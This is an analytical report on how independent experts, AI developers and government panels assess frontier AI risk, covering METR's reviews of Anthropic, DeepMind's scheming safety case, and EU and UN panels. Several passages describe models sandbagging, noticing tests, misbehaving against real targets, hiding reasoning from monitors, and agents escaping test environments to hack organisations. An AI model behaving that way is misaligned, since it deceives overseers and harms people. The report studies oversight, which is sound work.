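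A model's awareness that it is being tested is a more immediate problem for judging its behaviour than for judging its ability. A model that avoids cheating because it recognises a test may cheat elsewhere, but solving a hard biology problem in a test shows that it has the ability to do so. Capability results would mislead if a model failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found by December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence of their attempting it spontaneously. That evidence is now a year old, and a panel would want the test repeated on the model it was judging.

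Bad behaviour in a test should still count against a model that thinks the test is a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model has noticed that it is being tested. Panel members could compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use, as researchers did when they measured the emissions of Volkswagen cars on the road.

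The panel might also read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which is one way to learn whether it suspects it is being tested. This method may become less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### The National Academies committee

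The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) came from a traditional expert committee. Its task was to consider how AI-based biological design tools, and the data used to train them, could increase or reduce biosecurity risks, especially from transmissible agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic. The US Department of Defense was among the sponsors.

The committee tried to isolate what AI adds. It divided biological engineering into designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result, and asked where AI tools made a difference beyond what people could already do. It found the largest gains in coming up with ideas and designs. It then applied this approach to three possible misuses:

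- AI tools could already design toxins, but the resulting harm would probably be local.
- They might predict a few features that make an existing pathogen more harmful, but the data were poor and the biology was complex.
- No available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no data that could train one to do so.

It also found that AI did not necessarily make the physical work easier. Someone would still have to produce a design and see whether it worked.

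The committee's finding about new viruses is now out of date as a general statement about what AI tools can do. In September 2025, six months after the report came out, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that AI models had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. This does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus, because the researchers used a known virus as a template and viruses of this kind do not infect people.

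The committee also concentrated on specialised tools trained on biological data. General-purpose models now do some of the same work. Mythos Preview's average score on an RNA sequence design task beat those of three-quarters of the leading American specialists who had tried it, according to *RSP Evaluations*. AISI's earlier tests of more than 30 models found them far ahead of PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The uplift trial on virology protocols suggests that models now help people plan laboratory work as well as design molecules.

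The point about physical work has held up better. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, which covers events up to at least September 2026, still notes that people would have to make and evaluate an AI-generated design before knowing whether it was useful. The low feasibility scores for Mythos 5.2 are consistent with this, though the committee warned that improved laboratory automation could weaken the barrier.

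The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy in which government agencies would agree in advance on which developments should trigger a new assessment. For example, if researchers established clear links between viruses' genetic sequences and how harmful they are, officials should test whether AI models could use those links to design more harmful viruses. This is a sensible way to keep an expert judgment current without convening a new committee for every model. But the committee treated new biological datasets as the leading sign of new abilities, and an agency that watched mainly for new datasets could easily have missed the progress of general-purpose models.

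## Outside experts whom AI companies have let in

The National Academies' committee could judge what AI tools in general were likely to do, but outsiders need a developer's permission to examine its private evidence about a particular model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, on terms that have changed a good deal since 2025.

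In these reviews, METR usually judges whether the evidence supports what Anthropic has written about one risk. METR only partly fits the definition of an independent expert panel because Anthropic's opponents, unlike the residents of the Ohio Valley, have no say in the terms.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude should not count as an audit. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, nobody formally expected the results to affect whether the companies released the models, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Its later reviews had much better access and were published, though it is harder to say how far they influenced Anthropic's decisions.

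### The first three reviews

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, though not negligible, because the models were unreliable at long, complicated tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning while doing them, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

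METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on a good deal of private evidence. Anthropic gave METR the full report, a draft critique by one of its internal teams, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its autonomy thresholds. METR also interviewed key staff, asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, and sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions on which its own verdict would depend. Anthropic answered the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

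Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from the public version. These were short and mostly about how Anthropic trained its models. METR thought the reasons for removing them were sound, but it wanted readers to know more about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an older model and Opus 4. The final version therefore disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the extra computing power with METR, though it did not include the estimate itself.

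METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might reason its way to bad behaviour "instinctually", without writing down anything a monitor could catch. It also doubted Anthropic's claim that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since the model might benefit from misleading researchers while it waited for a better opportunity. METR thought that stronger elicitation, such as having the model vote among 1,000 attempts, might get Opus 4 to do hour-long software tasks reliably, though this would be too expensive to be much use to a saboteur.

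An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The published version listed 9 and 3, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. The report improved, as the Boston risk assessment did under repeated review. But someone who read only the published review could easily think Anthropic's original case was stronger than it was. In its next two reviews, METR avoided this by publishing separate assessments of the original and revised versions and recommending that people read the first.

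METR next reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of what METR received for that review: five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed again that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model had noticed it was being tested, which could have made Anthropic's tests of its behaviour less sensitive. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

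METR admitted that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable evidence to use, but it could not have informed the decision to release the model. A few weeks without a major incident is also too short a record to rule out rare catastrophes, as is the safety record of level 4 laboratories.

In May METR was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed very little, because the sample was small, the questions were crude and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly,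 Anthropic had considered the danger of AI taking over research completely but overlooked that AI could speed research up substantially before then.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. So Anthropic was probably right but hadn't given adequate reasons. An expert panel reviewing a safety case would do well to give separate verdicts on the conclusion and the argument, because a developer that reaches the right conclusion with a weak argument may be wrong the next time.

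### Who decides what the public sees

In August 2026 Anthropic produced a new risk report, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight because it was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. The reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change during its check of the text. They made minor changes, mostly to wording, in response to the company's comments.

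There is no particular reason to doubt this, and the May review shows that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic in public. But a veto affects what readers can infer even if the company never uses it. If a company allowed favourable reviews to appear and blocked damaging ones, every published review could still truthfully state that the company had removed nothing. To rule this out, readers would need to know about every review that had been started. A convener could announce each review when it begins, so that people would notice if one never appeared. IUCN has a simpler solution for its panels, which is that the company paying for the advice cannot keep the conclusions secret.

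Anthropic had already announced better terms for future work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". In September the company had promised stronger outside assessment, and it had also signed a White House accord with a similar pledge. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Instead, outside evaluators would see the evidence and publish their reasoning about the risks. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

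The main terms appear in a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*:

- Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.
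- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models.
- METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what is behind it.

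The last term gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because METR can embarrass it for redacting too much. This works only if people care about METR's opinion and METR is willing to risk annoying Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

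### The assessment of November 2026

By then, METR had nearly finished its most ambitious project at Anthropic, an attempt to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI helps build better AI, dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than outsiders expect, leaving them less time to test each model.

METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

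The data included scores for models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees, so it could measure progress that an outsider watching product launches would miss. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, by contrast, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write as they work, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

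Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. The published part of the evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many tests:

| Analysis of the index | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
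|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% range, allowing for error in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The third row is probably the most useful guide to the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about as well as the main one. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look too fast, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

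METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply started adding computing power faster. Its subjective guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's own staff had not reached a consensus.

The table alone is rather weak support for "about twice as fast", but METR had better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and said that readers would have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

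The terms for this project let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public, so they were much broader than the terms it announced in October. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, which is a wider aim than protecting customers' data or legal advice. Whether this evidence would have stayed in the report under the new categories depends on how Anthropic interprets them, especially the one about the design of its models.

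Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their research. The second reason is a serious one for people who worry about AI progress, because publishing ways to speed up research could make the problem worse, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

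Someone else could read the evidence in private, as the federal judge did in the Boston case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggests that Congress should subpoena the full version. Anthropic could also show the same material to a second evaluator and let it publish a verdict. If the two evaluators disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence was open to interpretation, which METR says was true of much of what it saw.

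Readers have to replace the missing evidence with assumptions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material. Cotra assumed that a model's ability depends on the amount of computing power used to train it and the quality of the training methods. If the pace of progress has doubled without faster growth in computing power, the methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.

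Better methods require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to √(labour × computing power). Doubling the rate with the same computing power therefore takes four times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final, very uncertain guess is that AI makes each researcher about ten times as productive.

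In informal polls where they voted with emoji, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12 on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two figures seem to agree, but figures this uncertain could easily do so by chance. The redacted measures might have settled the matter directly.

Anthropic also narrowed the scope of METR's review. The two had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been harmless, but a company that can drop questions during a review can avoid unfavorable findings without having to redact them.

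### An early warning threshold

The same investigation allowed METR to check the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these reports cover events up to about a month before publication, so this one concerned the models that existed on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

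Much of the disagreement was about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. According to Brinsa, the public version of the August report said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it said was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. "Less than two" describes that figure accurately, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

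Because METR had both versions, it could report that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private. This is the best evidence so far that private access benefits the public. Outsiders with only the public report might have criticised its survey methods or wording, but they could not have known that the company had doubts of its own.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In a securities filing at the beginning of November, the company had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met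 the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not credit METR's finding, and might have made the change anyway.

METR gave its verdict on the July models 16 weeks after the date the report covered, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later. Sixteen weeks is quick compared with the panels on PFOA or the Boston laboratory. But if research really is moving twice as fast, 16 weeks now bring about as much progress as 32 weeks used to, so the same delay leaves the public further behind.

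### How independent are the reviewers?

SE Gyges, writing in September 2026, and Evelyn Aswad, writing in the online journal Just Security in October, questioned whether people in METR's position can be independent at all. Their objections concerned staffing, social ties and authority that a company can revoke.

Evaluators and AI companies recruit from the same small group of people, which can create conflicts of interest. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work. Disclosure is useful, but it protects less than the World Bank's rule that Inspection Panel members may never work for the Bank Group afterwards. A similar permanent ban could discourage good candidates, because many of the best jobs in the field are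 at the companies under review. A ban of a year or two might be a reasonable compromise.

Social ties are harder to regulate. People who share an office for months may become reluctant to embarrass one another, and evaluators who already think like the developers may make the same mistakes. But the November finding does not seem to have confirmed what METR already believed. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and in May METR had rejected the argument of a company it knew well. A panel could reduce the risk of shared assumptions by including a few people from outside AI, such as statisticians or specialists in aircraft or nuclear safety.

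The strongest objection is that the company can revoke the reviewers' authority. Anthropic compared its new arrangement to bank regulators placing resident examiners in the largest banks, but those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and METR took no money for the assessment, but it still needed Anthropic's permission to study the company's internal research. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

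So far, METR has not lost access to Anthropic by criticizing it, and its access increased after the harsh review in May. This is encouraging, but a company may be more tolerant of a reviewer who criticizes its argument but agrees with its conclusion. Nobody knows yet how a company would respond if METR announced that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem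 was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts could both be partly true. Somebody whose job includes talking to METR could still share more than the company allows, and a company could enforce its rules most strictly against people who make trouble. Outsiders cannot tell from the public statements whether either happened. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, evaluators may get more guarded answers, whatever their contract says about access. Before a review starts, the company and the reviewers could agree in writing on who may talk to the reviewers and about what, and the company could promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the agreement.

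In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies seldom make structured claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. If so, even a fully independent reviewer would mostly be offering an opinion, and readers would need to see the evidence to decide how much to trust it.

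### Reviewing a safety case without special access

Google DeepMind came closer than most companies to making a structured claim when it published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not do severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, so showing that the model lacked either one would be enough. DeepMind tested for both and argued that the model did not have enough of either.

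*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders, from City St George's, University of London, and two other organisations, reviewed the safety case. Each worked about one day a week for three months, which adds up to about four months of one person's time. They first read DeepMind's paper separately and noted their concerns. They then applied Assurance 2.0, a method for examining safety arguments that looks for "defeaters", or doubts that could overturn a step. Two members each took one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The team also made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, worked through four of them in detail, and developed the three most promising arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

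The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and publishing its tests, but found large gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society, not the company, should decide what counts as severe. That is a respectable position on values, but nobody can check whether a model is incapable of severe harm without a definition. The reviewers had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

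The reviewers also questioned DeepMind's argument that, because people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, an AI under similar supervision would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind offered little evidence for this beyond a short paragraph about the past. The reviewers pointed to a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024. It got past the normal checks without anyone hiding anything, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

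Their other main example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. That loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so it does not support their point. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about a model that causes harm on purpose. But the CrowdStrike case refutes the general claim that supervised people cannot cause severe harm, and a hostile model could presumably cause a similar failure deliberately and make it look like a mistake.

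It was also unclear how long the safety case would hold, because DeepMind did not explain what change in the model's behaviour would invalidate it. The model was supposed to be safe because it lacked certain abilities, including the ability to understand its own situation. Developers want their products to have that ability, so DeepMind could be expected to strengthen it.

The reviewers had very little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft near the end. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research. They also did not know whether "the model" included the tools, memory and safeguards around it, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees could use it, or for what. If DeepMind had analysed the hazards in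 more detail, the reviewers did not have the documents.

Some of the gaps the reviewers found may therefore be in the published paper and not in DeepMind's own work. METR could have asked the staff these questions. But anyone can compare the review with DeepMind's paper and decide who is right, and a reader who does so can see that the Knight Capital example falls short. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check most of the evidence behind the November assessment. An AI company that wanted thorough criticism could have both kinds of review, with one team working from private evidence and another from a detailed public safety case.

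### A proof that others could check

OpenAI convinced outsiders much more easily of a claim in mathematical physics. On 26 October 2026 it released an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

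A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In its statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Software had already checked the steps. It can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but specialists still have to judge whether the definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind.

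The committee's independence mattered less than METR's does, because readers did not have to trust the committee. Anyone with the necessary knowledge can examine the proof, and anyone who suspects the committee of favouring OpenAI can rerun the checking software. OpenAI could also keep its model's workings secret without weakening the proof, since a proof's validity does not depend on how it was found. At Anthropic, METR was asking about the workings themselves, so its evidence was the information that the company kept secret.

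Outsiders could check a few claims about AI models almost as openly as the proof. A developer that says its model can solve a particular problem can publish the solution. But no single result can show that a model cannot help make a weapon, or that its safeguards will stop anyone who tries, so reviewers usually need the company's records to assess such claims.

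## Panels on AI appointed by governments and international bodies

METR could read Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed. A government can compel a company to hand over its records, and the European Union gave itself that power in the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The Act also provides for a panel of scientists who can tell officials when to use that power.

### The European Union's scientific panel

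The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the panel in June 2026 to advise its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The panel's most important task is to warn the AI Office of systemic risks. Under the Act, these are risks of large-scale harm across the EU, for example to public health or safety, from the most capable general-purpose models.

The panel has 60 members, the maximum allowed by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out how it works. Normally only three members work on a given task: a rapporteur, who leads it, and two contributors. The Commission chose the members from applicants to a public call. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Going by the members named in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, 11 come from elsewhere,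 including Canada, China and the United States. Most members work at universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair.

During their two-year term, members may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their own interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The employment restriction does not cover jobs held before or after the term. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. The regulation also does not stop members from joining a developer the day after they leave the panel.

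It is also unclear which contracts should count as conflicts of interest. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models with developers' cooperation. Someone whose organization needs a company's permission to see its next model might hesitate to vote against that company. But banning people with such ties would exclude many of those who know how to test frontier models, so public declarations of those ties are probably the better safeguard.

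The Commission has a good deal of control over the panel. It appoints the chair, assigns members to tasks, runs the secretariat and decides whose term to renew. IUCN would have put a firewall between the Commission and the panel. The members' main protection is that they can prepare a warning on their own initiative. However, they are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they would be unpaid for preparing such a warning.

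### How a qualified alert would work

The Act calls a formal warning from the panel a "qualified alert". Suppose some members believe that a popular model can help people with basic training make a biological weapon, and that its safeguards are easy to evade. They would probably want to see the developer's test results. Their rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain the results if at least a third of the panel (20 members) agrees. The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without them. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and has two weeks to accept or refuse it. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read what the company sends.

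The panel then votes. An alert needs at least 31 votes, a majority of all the members. If the case rests on confidential documents, most of those voting will have to rely on what three colleagues tell them.

Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It can also issue one if it suspects that a model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. "Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard of proof than the C8 Science Panel's "more likely than not". That is reasonable for a warning, because a mistaken alert leads to an inquiry into the company, whereas a mistaken finding of a probable link could have cost DuPont hundreds of millions of dollars. But the risk must be "concrete", so general worries about where AI is heading don't qualify.

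The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to act on it or close it. If it asks for more information, the two weeks begin only when it has the answer. The Commission can then use any of these powers:

- It can demand information. Under Article 91, the company must supply what the Commission asks for, and risks a fine if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.
- It can have the model tested. Article 92 lets the Commission require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Panel members can be among them.
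- It can require changes. Under Article 93, it can tell the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it.

The Act calls the last group "requests", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. The company may also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead.

The standard of proof does not rise consistently with the severity of the measure. Before asking a company to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not attach this condition to a restriction or recall, which is more severe but need only meet the vaguer standard of being "necessary and appropriate". A company facing a recall would very likely raise this discrepancy in court.

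The EU panel's warnings could lead to a recall, but the panel cannot force the AI Office to act on them. The AI Office must explain why if it refuses to request information for the panel. The regulation doesn't require it to explain why it closes an alert, even though that decision matters more. The whale panel on Sakhalin could also only advise, and the company's lenders rarely stepped in when the company rejected its advice. But the company had to explain its refusals publicly, which was a better rule.

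### The panel's first six months

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a qualified alert. This is fairly weak evidence that there has not been one, since the regulation does not list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish. But the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions none in its account of the meeting on 23 November. The members were still discussing the scope of their first projects, on testing methods, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

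The panel's most concrete work so far followed incidents that summer in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. It held a special meeting on 9 October and contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent both companies. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, what the companies had changed as a result, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

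The Commission can send such requests on its own authority, so the panel influenced the questions but not the decision to send them. An alert would add little when the danger is already in the news, but more when only specialists have noticed the risk, such as a gradual improvement in how much a model can help an untrained biologist.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Its case is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count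 as a failure to assess risk. If they are wrong, the panel's alerts may have little force until a model is on the market, which could be too late for the most serious dangers.

The AI Office also has limited capacity to check what companies tell it. It employs more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three campaign groups argue that the Act's most demanding rules depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU should learn to verify them. The panel's 60 part-time members could help verify these declarations, but they cannot replace a permanent team of testers.

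### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a much broader mandate and no role in enforcement. Its annual report summarises existing research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and it can publish shorter briefs in between. The panel does not test models, and companies do not have to answer its questions.

Several UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, according to Euronews (2026). The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, although the United States objected that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate. The members will serve until February 2029. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the co-chairs as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

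The members of the UN's AI panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report about four months later, in time for an intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva. By comparison, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years to complete each assessment. The AI panel has to work faster because its subject changes faster, but this leaves outside scientists less time to find mistakes.

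The UN scientific panel's preliminary report covers the distribution of power as well as safety. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, the report warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud computing may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. It also notes that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems.

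Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) apply this last point to the panel itself in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They write that the panel's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them, such as an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

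A panel that may only summarise existing research has to use developers' evidence, because developers run so many of the tests. It could still tell readers which results an outsider has repeated and which depend on the developer's own account. The Nord-Cotentin group also started from an operator's figures, but it recalculated them and reported where they were wrong.

Tucker and colleagues also wanted to know where the members disagreed. The report says that no member endorses every point, but it does not identify the disputed points. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear why catastrophic risks from frontier AI received so much more space than harm from existing systems, and noticed that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members. The members may consider catastrophic risks the greatest danger, but readers cannot tell whether that is the reason without an account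 of how the members chose their topics.

### The dispute over members' interests

Governments disagreed about how independent the UN panel should be from them, but they widely agreed that it should be independent of the technology industry. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. These four would probably be ineligible for the EU's panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's earlier *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have barred anyone with direct ties to industry or government from the main committee, and allowed at most three people with industry ties in each working group. That would have let the panel use the companies' knowledge without giving their staff a say in its conclusions.

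The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain fund the panel, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by technology wealth. Tucker and colleagues complained that the report named these donors without giving amounts or conditions and included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of improper influence.

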